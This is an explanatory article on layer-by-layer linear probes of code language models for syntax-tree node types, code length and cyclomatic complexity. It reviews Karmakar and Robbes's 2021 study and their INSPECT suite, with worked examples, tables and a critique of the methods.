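# Where code language models encode program structure: layer-by-layer linear probes for syntax-tree node types, code length and cyclomatic complexity

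## The three code properties and how a layer-by-layer probe works

A code language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of source code to fill in missing pieces of a program or to continue it. The network processes its input through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for every piece of the input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those vectors, without changing the network, to test whether some property of the program can be recovered from them. Training one probe per layer produces a layer profile, which shows how easy the property is to recover at each layer.

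Researchers had probed language and image models since about 2015, but they began probing code models later. When Karmakar and Robbes wrote *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021), they knew of only one earlier probe of a code model, a coarse test of programming-language identification. Models were already good at tasks like code completion, but it was unclear what they had learned about code itself. Karmakar and Robbes built four probing tasks. One was to detect misspelled type names. The other three concern properties that a tool can compute for any function: the grammatical type of a token, the function's length and the complexity of its control flow. Probes need a model's internal vectors, so the published work covers models with open weights.

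### Three properties of one Java method

The following method adds up the positive numbers in an array.

```
int f(int[] a){ int s=0; for(int x : a){ if(x>0) s+=x; } return s; }
```

The function `f` is 37 tokens long, counting as Java's lexer does, with every bracket and semicolon as a separate token. Code length prediction rarely requires the exact count. Karmakar and Robbes sorted functions into five ranges, each 50 tokens wide, which puts `f` in the lowest range. A random guess among the five is right 20% of the time. Language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a long identifier can become several pieces, so the length in the label differs somewhat from the length of the sequence the model processes.

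The grammatical types come from an abstract syntax tree (AST), the tree of grammatical units that a parser builds from the tokens. As Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, explain, the leaves of the tree correspond to tokens in the source, and the inner nodes carry the syntax. Here is part of the tree for `f`, with node names in the style of the widely used parser tree-sitter:

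```
method_declaration
├─ integral_type                        int
├─ identifier                           f
├─ formal_parameters                    (int[] a)
└─ block
   ├─ local_variable_declaration        int s=0;
   ├─ enhanced_for_statement            for(int x : a)
   │  └─ block
   │     └─ if_statement
   │        ├─ parenthesized_expression
   │        │  └─ binary_expression     x>0
   │        └─ expression_statement
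   │           └─ assignment_expression s+=x
   └─ return_statement                  return s;
```

AST node tagging is the task of predicting the node type for a given token. The difficulty depends on which node the probe must predict. The variable `x` occurs three times in `f`, and its leaf is an `identifier` every time, which a classifier could nearly guess from the spelling. The leaf's parent is a `for` statement the first time, a comparison the second and an assignment the third. To predict the parent correctly, a probe needs vectors that contain some information about the code around `x`.

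Cyclomatic complexity measures control flow, the order in which statements can run. One draws a control flow graph, with a node for each step and an edge for each possible jump from one step to the next. For `f` the graph has 5 nodes and 6 edges:

```
1  s=0                  → 2
2  another x in a?      → 3 (yes), 5 (no)
3  x>0?                 → 4 (yes), 2 (no)
4  s+=x                 → 2
5  return s
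```

The measure is then

M = E − N + 2P

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of connected components, which is 1 for a single function. So `f` has M = 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. The formula goes back to McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, who gave a plain sequence of two steps the value 1 and an if-then-else the value 2. He wanted a measure other than size because he had met Fortran programs that were "physically small but untestable".

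M counts linearly independent paths. An empty array takes `f` along 1-2-5, an array with one negative number along 1-2-3-2-5, and an array with one positive number along 1-2-3-4-2-5. Every other run is a combination of these three. With the array {5, −1}, for instance, the number of times the program crosses each edge equals the count for the third path plus the count for the second, minus the count for the first. McCabe got the number from graph theory by adding an imaginary edge from the exit back to the entry, which turns paths into circuits. The number of independent circuits in a connected graph is edges minus nodes plus one, and the imaginary edge adds one more, which gives the 2 in the formula.

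In code with ordinary two-way branches, M is also the number of decisions plus one. `f` has two decisions, the loop and the `if`, so M is 3. This shortcut makes M easy to compute, but it also means that a classifier could do well by counting keywords, or even by guessing from length, since longer functions tend to branch more. Karmakar and Robbes's labels run from 0 to 9, although the formula gives every function at least 1. Their tool presumably counts only decisions, which would put `f` in class 2.

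### From tokens to hidden states

All the models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, the results for the whole input form H⁰, and each layer computes the next set from the last:

Hˡ = encoderˡ(Hˡ⁻¹), for l = 1, 2, …, L

A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. If each vector has 768 numbers, a common size, and the model adds one extra token at each end, it represents `f` with about 30,000 numbers at every layer.

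Within a layer, the mixing of tokens happens through attention. Each hidden state produces three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other token's value flows in:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + mask) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds each step's output to that step's input, so traces of the original token can persist through many layers. The vector for the `x` in `x>0` starts out with a name and a position, and after these steps it can also reflect the `if` before it and the assignment after it.

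The mask in the formula distinguishes the three transformer designs. It contains 0 where one token may draw on another and minus infinity where it may not. In an encoder, all entries are 0, so each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. In a decoder-only model, which generates text from left to right, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. An encoder-decoder first processes a source text in both directions, then generates a target text in which each new token draws on the whole source and the target so far. The designs are similar enough that in *UniXcoder*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a single model to work in all three ways by changing the mask and a marker at the front of the input.

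This difference strongly affects what a probe can recover. In an encoder, the vector for the first token of `f`, the return type `int`, can reflect the parameter list and body that follow, and hence the fact that `f` is a method. In a decoder-only model, that vector cannot reflect later tokens, and there are no earlier ones. Since `int` could equally well begin a variable declaration, no probe can determine from the vector that `f` is a method.

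Four models recur in the experiments, all with 12 layers of 768 numbers in the versions that researchers usually probe:

- BERT is an encoder for English. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on books and Wikipedia to restore words hidden from the input, and to judge whether one sentence really followed another. It had no training in code as such, which makes it the usual baseline.
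- CodeBERT is an encoder of the same kind for six programming languages. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, had it restore hidden tokens in pairs of functions and documentation, and also detect which tokens a small generator had swapped for plausible substitutes.
- GraphCodeBERT is an encoder that also takes in a graph of data flow, which records where each variable gets its value. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *GraphCodeBERT*, trained it to restore hidden tokens, to predict missing edges of that graph and to match the graph's nodes to tokens in the code.
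- UniXcoder is the three-way model just mentioned. Its five objectives are restoring hidden tokens, predicting the next token, filling in hidden spans, recognising two slightly different encodings of the same fragment as a pair, and writing the fragment's comment.

The models differ in their exposure to syntax trees. GraphCodeBERT's training code was parsed only to find the variables, because the full tree was considered needlessly deep. UniXcoder had the tree itself in its training input, flattened into a sequence with an opening and a closing marker for each inner node. These markers were removed at random half the time so that the model would also cope with plain code. A high score on node types is therefore less surprising in UniXcoder than in BERT.

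### The probe

Linear probes in their layer-by-layer form come from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers and likened the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Each one computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the vector under study, W a matrix with one row per class, b a list of offsets, and p the predicted probability of each class. For ten classes of complexity and vectors of 768 numbers, that makes 7,690 adjustable parameters, against 110 million in BERT. Finding the best W and b is a convex problem, so there is no danger of getting stuck in a poor local solution.

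The procedure for code runs as follows, with the settings that Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, used for a larger suite of probes:

1. Collect functions and compute their labels with a tool. INSPECT has 10,000 Java methods per task, equally many in each class, so that chance accuracy is simple to state: 10% with ten classes.
2. Freeze the model, run every function through it and store a vector from each layer.
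3. Train a separate probe on each layer's vectors, with 60% of the functions for training and 20% for choosing settings.
4. Measure each probe's accuracy on the last 20%, which played no part in training.
5. Plot accuracy against layer.

Probing takes little compute: one task on eight models took about six hours on a single consumer graphics card. The method has changed little since. *LPASS* (2025) also describes placing a classifier after each layer of a large language model, and gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example target.

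A rising profile means that deeper layers make information easier to use, not that they add any. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a whole layer can contain no more information about the input than the layer before it. The tokens of `f` and their order, which are all an ordinary parser uses, already determine its syntax and complexity. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain all the same information, but they would not help a person recognize the lion in time to run.

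In the image classifiers, probe accuracy rose at almost every layer. In ResNet-50, for example, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. But those probes predicted the same classes that the network was trained to output, and training makes those classes easy to separate at the last layer. None of the four models above had to output cyclomatic complexity, so there is no general reason for probe accuracy on it to keep rising through the last layer, and it could peak at any layer.

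### Which vector to probe

A layer produces one hidden state per token, but a linear probe takes a single vector as input. For AST node tagging, each label belongs to a token, so the probe can use that token's hidden state. Length and complexity are properties of the whole function, so researchers have to choose a single vector to represent it.

The usual choice is the summary token, [CLS], which BERT, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT place in front of every input. Researchers conventionally treat its vector as a representation of the whole input. At layer 0 this vector is the same for every function, so a probe on it can do no better than chance. Any information about the function that it holds in later layers has arrived through attention. A single vector can therefore gain information from one layer to the next, even though, as argued above, a whole layer cannot.

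It is doubtful that the [CLS] vector is a good summary before fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that BERT's is not a meaningful sentence representation at that stage, because it was shaped only by the task of judging sentence pairs. The vector seems even less likely to be a good summary in the two code encoders, which dropped the sentence-pair task. None of their training objectives, as their papers define them, involves a prediction made from the [CLS] vector. A poor score for complexity on that vector may therefore mean that the information is spread over the other tokens and was never collected in [CLS].

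Averaging the hidden states of all tokens avoids this problem. UniXcoder's two objectives for whole fragments use this average, so it is the natural choice for that model. But averaging complicates the probe for length. Each token's starting vector includes a position embedding, and the average of the embeddings for positions 1 to 37 differs from the average for positions 1 to 200. A probe may therefore be able to tell long functions from short ones at layer 0, before the model has done any processing. In decoder-only models, a token can't draw on the tokens after it, so the last token is used as the summary instead of one at the front.

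### Why the classifier is weak on purpose

A stronger classifier would often score higher, but it would then be unclear whether the score came from information in the model's vectors or from the classifier's own computation. Karmakar and Robbes avoid probes with a hidden layer for this reason, since such a probe might learn to compute the property itself. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a vector. If a layer's vectors shift steadily along some direction as branches are added, the probe can divide that direction into ten ranges and predict the complexity from them. It will mostly fail if the number of branches depends on features that are informative only in combination. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) adds that larger probes need more training data.

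A layer profile needs a limited probe because it records how easily information can be accessed at each layer. By the inequality above, a perfect probe with access to a whole layer could never do better at layer 8 than at layer 0. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method by Belinkov (2021), reports the contrary position of Pimentel and colleagues, who hold that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. Their position seems right for estimating information, but a layer profile has a different purpose.

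Even a linear probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks what to compare it with. The baseline could be chance, the same network with random weights, or a control task with arbitrary labels. Karmakar and Robbes cared less about raw accuracy than about differences between models and between layers.

### What the study of natural language led researchers to expect

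The early work on code borrowed its expectations from English, above all from Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*. They probed BERT's [CLS] vector at every layer with ten tasks and concluded that surface features sit at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Six of the ten show how far the figures bear this out (accuracy in percent):

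| Task | Category | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Disturbed word order | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Singular or plural subject | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
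| Replaced noun or verb | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |

Sentence length fits the slogan, and so do the two tasks about trees. The other tasks fit it less closely. Accuracy on word order, which is classed as syntax, peaks at layer 9 and hardly falls afterwards, while accuracy on the number of the subject, which is classed as meaning, peaks at layer 6. On sentence length, a BERT with random weights beats the trained one by 21.4 points at layer 12. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training replaces such basic features with more complex information.

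*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) also found a similar order in BERT: parts of speech first, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same sequence in a Dutch model, but the information for each task was spread over many layers, and the most useful layers were generally early in the second half of the model.

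If the same pattern holds for `f`, its length should be easiest to recover in the first few layers and the node types of its tokens around the middle. Cyclomatic complexity has no counterpart among the English tasks. The closest may be subject-verb agreement, which Jawahar and colleagues also tested. Layer 8 did best with up to two nouns of the wrong number between subject and verb, and layer 9 did best with three or four. If relations over longer distances take more layers to work out, a property that depends on how loops and branches fit together across a whole function might be easiest to recover in a later layer than the type of a single token. This is a guess by analogy, based on a shift of one layer in the English data.

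The broadest check on the claim about syntax is *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), which reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers, all on natural language. The middle layers are the most common answer among the 56 probing studies that report where syntactic information is easiest to recover. These studies typically describe syntax as stronger there and weaker elsewhere, and Graichen and colleagues favor an account of gradual, overlapping change over one of separate stages. They also note that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers largely arbitrarily. BERT and its variants account for 58% of all the results in the database, so much of the agreement concerns one family of encoders. The review excludes encoder-decoder models.

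## The first study, 2021: four probes on BERT, CodeBERT, CodeBERTa and GraphCodeBERT

Karmakar and Robbes presented their 2021 study in a ten-minute talk at ASE, a software engineering conference, in its track for new ideas and emerging results. They described the results as preliminary and hoped that a larger suite of probes could become a "pseudo-benchmark", a set of checks that developers run on a new code model while still building it. The layer-by-layer results take up only one figure and a few short paragraphs, but they appear to be the earliest for syntax-tree node types, code length and cyclomatic complexity.

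The four models can be roughly ranked by their exposure to code, from BERT with the least to GraphCodeBERT with the most. CodeBERT and CodeBERTa fall in between. Both were trained on code and its documentation, but CodeBERTa is smaller, with 6 layers instead of 12. All three code models were trained on CodeSearchNet, a collection of 6.4 million methods in six languages from GitHub. If training on code puts program structure into the hidden states, probe accuracy should rise from BERT to GraphCodeBERT.

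### The datasets and their labels

Karmakar and Robbes took Java methods from several of the largest projects in 50K-C, a collection of projects that compile. For each task, they built a dataset of 10,000 samples, divided equally among the labels. They released all four datasets, and other researchers later reused them.

| Task | Labels | Samples per label | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
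| Code length prediction | 5 ranges (0–50 tokens, 50–100 and so on) | 2,000 | token counts from ANTLR, a parser generator |
| AST node tagging | 20 node types | 500 | syntax trees of the methods |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0 to 9 | 1,000 | Metrix++, a code metrics tool |
| Invalid type detection | valid or misspelled | 5,000 | letters swapped at random |

Balancing the classes matters most for complexity, because most functions in ordinary code hardly branch. The sample output in Metrix++'s *Workflow* covers part of Boost, a set of C++ libraries. Of the 2,446 code regions there, 77% have complexity 0 and only four have complexity 9. A classifier that always answered 0 would score 77% on code like that, but only 10% on the balanced dataset.

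For the fourth task, the researchers swapped neighboring letters in the names of primitive types. In the example that Karmakar and Robbes gave in 2023, `float` became `flaot`. A Java parser accepts `flaot x;` because `flaot` could be a class defined elsewhere, so the researchers counted the task as semantic rather than syntactic. But it tests little semantic knowledge, since a model that has seen `float` many thousands of times only needs to recognize that `flaot` is an odd string.

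The researchers chose node tagging because a model that completes code has to produce a token that fits the syntax, and they thought this implicitly required knowing the node type. All four tasks used the same linear classifier.

### Why the complexity labels start at 0

Metrix++'s *Overview* describes the tool's metric as McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, but the tool evidently reports the number of decisions without adding one. McCabe's formula never gives an ordinary function less than 1, whereas 0 is both the minimum and by far the most common value in the Boost output, which fits straight-line functions because they have no decisions. The tool's tutorial for programmers also supports this reading, since its standard method for adding a metric is to count the matches of a text pattern, starting at zero unless the programmer sets another value. JavaNCSS also counts the places where control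 flow splits, but according to its *Specification*, it gives every method a minimum of 1. So the labels 0 to 9 correspond to M from 1 to 10, and `f` does belong in class 2.

Shifting every label by one doesn't affect the probe, because it uses the ten labels only as class names. The counting method matters more. If Metrix++ uses its standard method, it computes cyclomatic complexity by counting branching keywords and symbols, without building a control flow graph. Counting tokens such as `if`, `for` and `while` would then come close to reproducing the labels, although Karmakar and Robbes expected complexity to be hard to predict from a sequence of tokens because it depends on the independent paths through the code.

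The classes also mix code with very different structures. Metrix++ offers a variant of the metric that counts a whole `switch` statement only once, which implies that the ordinary version counts every case. A flat list of eight cases can therefore get the same label as eight nested `if` statements. McCabe was aware of this problem. He had programmers limit each module to a complexity of 10, which he called "reasonable, but not magical", but he made an exception for large case statements. The top label in the dataset, 9, matches his limit of 10. The study therefore never tested the probes on the kind of code that worried him, such as the subroutines in *A Complexity Measure* that scored between 16 and 64 and had a reputation for being troublesome.

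### Accuracy against chance

These are the accuracies in percent, with the best model for each task in bold:

| Model | Length | Node types | Complexity | Misspelled types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| BERT | **76.05** | 89.90 | 42.65 | 86.85 |
| CodeBERT | 68.15 | 89.45 | 41.40 | 93.85 |
| CodeBERTa | 70.35 | **92.55** | 40.80 | 90.10 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.10 | 85.50 | **46.70** | **97.20** |

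All the scores are far above chance. Because chance differs between tasks, the best scores are easier to compare as a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score. That share is 94% for misspelled types, 92% for node types, 70% for length and 41% for complexity.

Only the probe for misspelled types shows the full expected rise in scores from BERT to GraphCodeBERT. On cyclomatic complexity, GraphCodeBERT scores highest, but CodeBERT and CodeBERTa score slightly below BERT. GraphCodeBERT scores lowest on node types, and BERT beats all three code models on code length.

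Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. Every score in the table is a multiple of 0.05, which is consistent with a test set of 2,000 samples, a fifth of the data. At that size, a score near 42% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. BERT beat CodeBERT for second place by 1.25 points on complexity and 0.45 points on node types, and either order could easily reverse on another sample of methods. BERT's 5-point lead on length and GraphCodeBERT's 4-point lead on complexity are harder to attribute to the choice of test methods.

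Karmakar and Robbes suggested that the hidden states may have no direct linear relation to complexity, and they planned to try a classifier with a hidden layer. Accuracy is also a harsh measure for this property, because a probe that predicted 6 for every method with seven decisions would put the methods in almost the right order but be scored wrong on all of them. The paper gives no average error or correlation, so it is hard to know how close the wrong predictions were.

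The length result is more surprising, because the researchers had expected the task to be easy and the code models still put about three methods in ten into the wrong range. Methods close to a boundary must account for some of these errors, since counts of 49 and 51 belong to different classes. The researchers were not surprised that BERT did best, given how much text it had trained on, but the cause may simply be its tokenizer, which splits off every punctuation mark, much as a Java lexer does. The tokenizer that CodeBERT inherited from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, can merge a run such as `);` into one piece. The number of positions in BERT's input may therefore be closer to the number the probe has to predict.

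### Layer profiles

Karmakar and Robbes plotted their results by layer, with one curve per model for each task. No layer was best for every task, and they took this as a sign that what the models had learned about code was spread over several layers. The code models' accuracy varied from one layer to the next, while BERT's curves were nearly flat.

The 2021 study did not identify a best layer for any of the properties, so its text neither supports nor contradicts the order that Jawahar and colleagues reported for English. Comparing the models by layer number is also difficult, because the sixth layer is the last in CodeBERTa but only halfway up in the other three.

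The most informative result is BERT's flat profile on Java, which lacks the clear rises and falls of its English profiles. The researchers found this reassuring, since BERT's high scores had raised the possibility that it somehow understood code. If a model analyzes its input in stages, those stages should be visible in its profile. A flat profile would be expected if information about the tokens enters the vectors early and the later layers change it little.

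That reading is plausible, but the curves alone do not establish it. A property could also stay equally accessible at all layers because the model uses it throughout. The study did not include a BERT with random weights, which would have helped to distinguish the two cases.

### Training on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples

Karmakar and Robbes also repeated the probes with 1% and 10% of the data. Accuracy rose with the number of samples, and the layer-by-layer profiles, which were jagged with 100 samples, became much smoother with 10,000. They showed the curves for misspelled types and reported the same effect for all tasks. They observed it again in their larger 2023 study.

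Chance explains part of this. With 100 samples, a probe for complexity has at most ten methods per class to train its 7,690 parameters. Many different parameter values fit so few examples perfectly, and which ones training finds depends on accidental features of those methods. Each layer has its own probe, so these effects differ between layers and look like peaks and dips in the profile. The test set may have added to this. If it shrank in proportion to the rest of the data, it held only about 20 methods at the smallest sample size, and each method counted for 5 percentage points of accuracy.

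Some of the unevenness may still have been real. A probe can need only a few examples to pick up a property from one layer but thousands to pick it up from another. More data would then bring the two layers' scores closer together, flattening the curve even though the layers differ. Models do differ in this way. On misspelled types, GraphCodeBERT with 100 samples beat BERT with 10,000. The researchers found no such advantage for node types or complexity.

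Repeating the experiment with several different sets of 100 samples would show whether the peaks are real or accidental, because only real peaks would stay in the same place. The paper reports no repeated draws or error bars.

Under both explanations, the shape of a profile depends on how much data the probes had, so a peak in a study with 1,000 samples may vanish in a study with 10,000. Even with 10,000, a rise of one or two points from one layer to the next is about the size of the sampling error. Comparisons between layers are a little more reliable than that suggests, because all layers are tested on the same methods, but a broad rise or fall over several layers is still more reliable than the exact position of a maximum.

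### Node types from a single token

GraphCodeBERT had the richest training of the four models but the lowest score on node types. Karmakar and Robbes suspected that it did poorly because the probe had to predict the node type from a single code token, without the data flow that the model had learned to use. Its other results fit this explanation, since it did best on complexity and misspelled types, where the input was a longer piece of code. But BERT and CodeBERT also received only one token, and they scored about four points higher. The explanation therefore works only if GraphCodeBERT depends on context more than they do, which the study did not test.

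The phrase "a single code token" also leaves the setup unclear. Each model may have processed a whole method before the probe used one token's vector, which could reflect the surrounding code, or each model may have received the token alone. If it received the token alone, the three occurrences of `x` in `f` would have had identical vectors, and no probe could have distinguished the one in the loop header from the one in the comparison. A score of 90% would then mostly mean that a token's spelling reveals its node type, as it does for a number, a string or the keyword `return`.

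Accuracy at layer 0 could have shown how much spelling contributes, because a token's vector there identifies the token but contains nothing about its neighbors. In the published curves, layer 0 is at chance for every task, but a node-type probe on the token's own starting vector should score well above 5%. The plotted value is therefore either a reference mark or a measurement on some other vector, such as the summary token, which is the same for every input at that stage. Without a measurement on each token's own starting vector, nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 93% accuracy comes from the layers and how much was available from the start. In 2023, Karmakar and Robbes replaced node tagging with other syntactic tasks.

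### Two explanations for BERT's scores

Karmakar and Robbes considered two explanations for BERT's strong results. BERT might encode the structure of code without specific training on code, or the code models might encode that structure less well than people had assumed. They thought the second more likely and concluded that code models needed better pre-training. Besides the flat profiles, they pointed to the misspelled types, where all three code models clearly outperformed BERT and did well with fewer samples. In 2023 they again attributed BERT's results to weak code models.

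If they are right, a model can reach about 43% on complexity with next to no knowledge of code. The keywords may well explain that score. `if`, `for`, `while` and `return` are common English words, so BERT has a vector for each of them from the start. A probe could estimate the number of branches fairly well from a summary that reflects only which words occurred in a method and roughly how often. It could also estimate the method's length, which is a further clue to complexity. If so, the code models gained so little over BERT because understanding control flow hardly helps with this task, and better pre-training might not raise the score much either.

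The English experiments of Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training can make length harder to recover. CodeBERT may have scored lower than BERT on the length of Java methods because it had learned more about Java, which is another reason BERT's higher score is weak evidence against the code models.

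## The INSPECT study, 2023: fifteen probes and how the profiles differ between models

Karmakar and Robbes posted INSPECT in December 2023 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2024. The name refers to both the paper and the software that runs the probes. INSPECT has fifteen tasks, compared with four in the first study, and covers eight code models as well as BERT. It keeps the tasks for length, cyclomatic complexity and misspelled types but drops node tagging, for reasons that also make the highest scores from 2021 less convincing.

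### Methods, vectors and training

The methods come from JEMMA, a dataset of about eight million Java methods that builds on 50K-C. Its size let Karmakar and Robbes fill ten equal-sized classes even when some labels were rare. They left out simple getters and setters, which only fetch or store a value, because these made the tasks too easy. They also preferred short methods, since many of the models accept at most 512 tokens. About 3% of the methods still exceeded that limit and were cut off at the end. Tokenizing the code removed comments, tabs and line breaks.

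For every layer of every model, training the linear probe means minimizing

−(1/n) Σ log p(correct class) + λ‖W‖²

over the n training samples, 6,000 for each task. The first term grows when the probe gives the correct class a low probability. The second, known as L2 regularization, grows with the size of the weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training methods. Karmakar and Robbes tuned λ for the probes instead of fixing it in advance. This matters for a layer profile because the numbers in the hidden states can be much larger at one layer than at another, and a single λ would then restrict some probes more than others.

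For tasks about whole methods, the probe received only the summary token's vector, because storing the hidden states of all tokens would have taken too much space. Even one vector per method and layer took up 9 to 12 GB per task. If a model had no BERT-style [CLS] token, the researchers looked up its summary token in the model's documentation or paper.

CodeBERT, CodeBERTa and GraphCodeBERT return from the first study. UniXcoder joins them, running as an encoder because it scored better that way. The other four models are new:

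- CodeT5 is an encoder-decoder that learned to fill in hidden spans of one to five tokens, to recognize which tokens are identifiers and to restore hidden identifiers.
- PLBART is an encoder-decoder that learned to repair code and text with hidden or deleted tokens. The version in INSPECT specializes in Java.
- JavaBERT is an encoder with BERT's hidden-token objective and a training set of about three million whole Java files.
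- CodeReviewer is an encoder-decoder for code review. It learned from diffs, which record the lines that a change adds and removes, and from reviewers' comments. With 223 million parameters it is the largest model in the study.

### Why keyword tagging replaced node tagging

Karmakar and Robbes said they dropped node tagging because it mixed identifiers with keywords and did not test whether a probe could generalize to keywords outside its training set.

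Suppose `return` occurs a few hundred times among the training tokens, always with the same node type. The probe can learn each token's label separately, so it only has to identify the token to classify `return` correctly in the test set. It will succeed even if the model represents `return` entirely differently from `break` and `continue`. A high score then shows that the hidden state identifies the token, as it does in almost any language model.

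*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measures this effect for parts of speech in a Czech-to-English translation model. It compares the probe's accuracy on words that appeared in its training sentences with its accuracy on similar words that did not. With 50 training sentences and the model's starting vectors, which ignore context, a linear probe scored 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones. With 500 sentences the gap was still 17 points. On the encoder's output, which reflects context, the gap was only about 3 points with 50 sentences, and it vanished with 30,000. The comparison has to leave out the most frequent words because they appear in any sample of sentences, but memorization is also hardest to avoid for those words. Java's keywords are an extreme case because there are few of them and they appear in almost every method.

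For keyword tagging, Karmakar and Robbes dealt with the problem by dividing the members of each class among the training, validation and test sets. The task has ten classes: four for keywords (one holds modifiers such as `private`, another flow control such as `return`), five for operators and one for symbols such as `{` and `;`. In their example, the probe is trained on `int`, `double`, `char` and `boolean` and tested on words including `float` and `short`. Memorizing the label of `int` doesn't help with `float` unless the model's vectors for the two words are similar.

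Four models took both tests (accuracy in percent):

| Model | Node tagging, 2021 | Keyword tagging, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| BERT | 89.9 | 54.0 |
| CodeBERT | 89.5 | 71.8 |
| CodeBERTa | 92.6 | 73.4 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 85.5 | 66.2 |

The three code models kept their order and lost 18 or 19 points each, while BERT lost 36 and fell from second place to last. Memorization by the probe would produce this pattern. BERT has a distinct vector for each common English word, which is all a probe needs to memorize labels, but the books and encyclopedia articles it was trained on contain little that would link `float` to `int`. Much of BERT's 89.9% therefore most likely came from token identity. The inference is weaker for the code models because the two tasks have different classes and the older one included identifiers. Running the same labels with a shared and a split vocabulary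 would show how much of each model's accuracy depends on token identity.

The new task removes memorization, but it also removes the part of node tagging that depended on syntax. The class of `float` is the same wherever it occurs, so a model can do well by grouping similar words without analyzing how they fit together. Identifier tagging, the other replacement, goes further by giving the model a single identifier with no code around it. The probe must predict from the summary token whether the identifier names a package, a class, a method or a variable. Karmakar and Robbes isolated the identifiers because package names rarely occur inside methods and had to be taken from import lines. Java programmers capitalize class names and usually not the others, which must account for part of the best score of 79.5%. The correct answer doesn't depend on context in either task, whereas it does for the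 three occurrences of `x` in `f`.

*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) had already found another way to separate syntax from token identity. Its probes predicted a token's route through the syntax tree, where [1,2,1] means going from the root to its first child, then to that node's second child, then to that node's first child. The baseline always guessed the most common route for each token, so on `f` it would give all three occurrences of `x` the same answer, although they sit in different places in the tree. The hidden states beat this baseline, and at the best layer the probes chose the wrong route, out of 15, only about 1% of the time for PLBART and CodeT5. BERT did worse than the code models. A lookup table of tokens cannot explain these results, so they are better evidence of syntax than the node-tagging scores of 2021.

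Researchers still split vocabularies between a probe's training and test data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, keeps every test token out of the probe's training data and argues that this makes control tasks unnecessary.

### Scores on the fifteen tasks

For each task, the table gives the percent accuracy of BERT and of the best code model, each at its best layer. It also gives the part of the network where the layer profile is highest.

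| Task | Chance | BERT | Best code model | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword tagging | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 (CodeReviewer) | first |
| Identifier tagging | 25 | 67.8 | 79.5 (CodeBERT) | middle |
| Code length | 20 | 81.3 | 88.5 (CodeReviewer) | first half |
| Number of different operators | 10 | 20.4 | 24.0 (CodeBERT) | middle |
| Number of different variables | 10 | 22.5 | 33.7 (GraphCodeBERT) | middle |
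| Number of control structures | 10 | 31.8 | 39.5 (GraphCodeBERT) | early-middle |
| Indentation depth | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 (CodeBERT) | middle |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 (CodeBERT) | early-middle |
| Npath complexity | 10 | 29.0 | 35.4 (GraphCodeBERT) | early-middle |
| Misspelled type | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 (GraphCodeBERT) | first half |
| Comparison replaced by assignment | 50 | 65.3 | 83.5 (CodeBERT) | early-middle |
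| Two neighboring tokens swapped | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 (CodeBERT) | late |
| Identifier replaced by another | 50 | 54.6 | 71.0 (GraphCodeBERT) | late |
| Keyword replaced at random | 50 | 62.4 | 64.3 (GraphCodeBERT) | middle |
| Keyword replaced by a related one | 50 | 61.5 | 65.0 (CodeT5) | late |

Training on code helps far more with individual tokens than with control flow. The best code model closes 55% of the gap between BERT and a perfect score on keyword tagging, but only 7.5% on cyclomatic complexity, where only CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT beat BERT. Karmakar and Robbes had expected the reverse, because code differs most from English in its structure. They suggest that transformers may make poor use of this structure because they treat code as a sequence.

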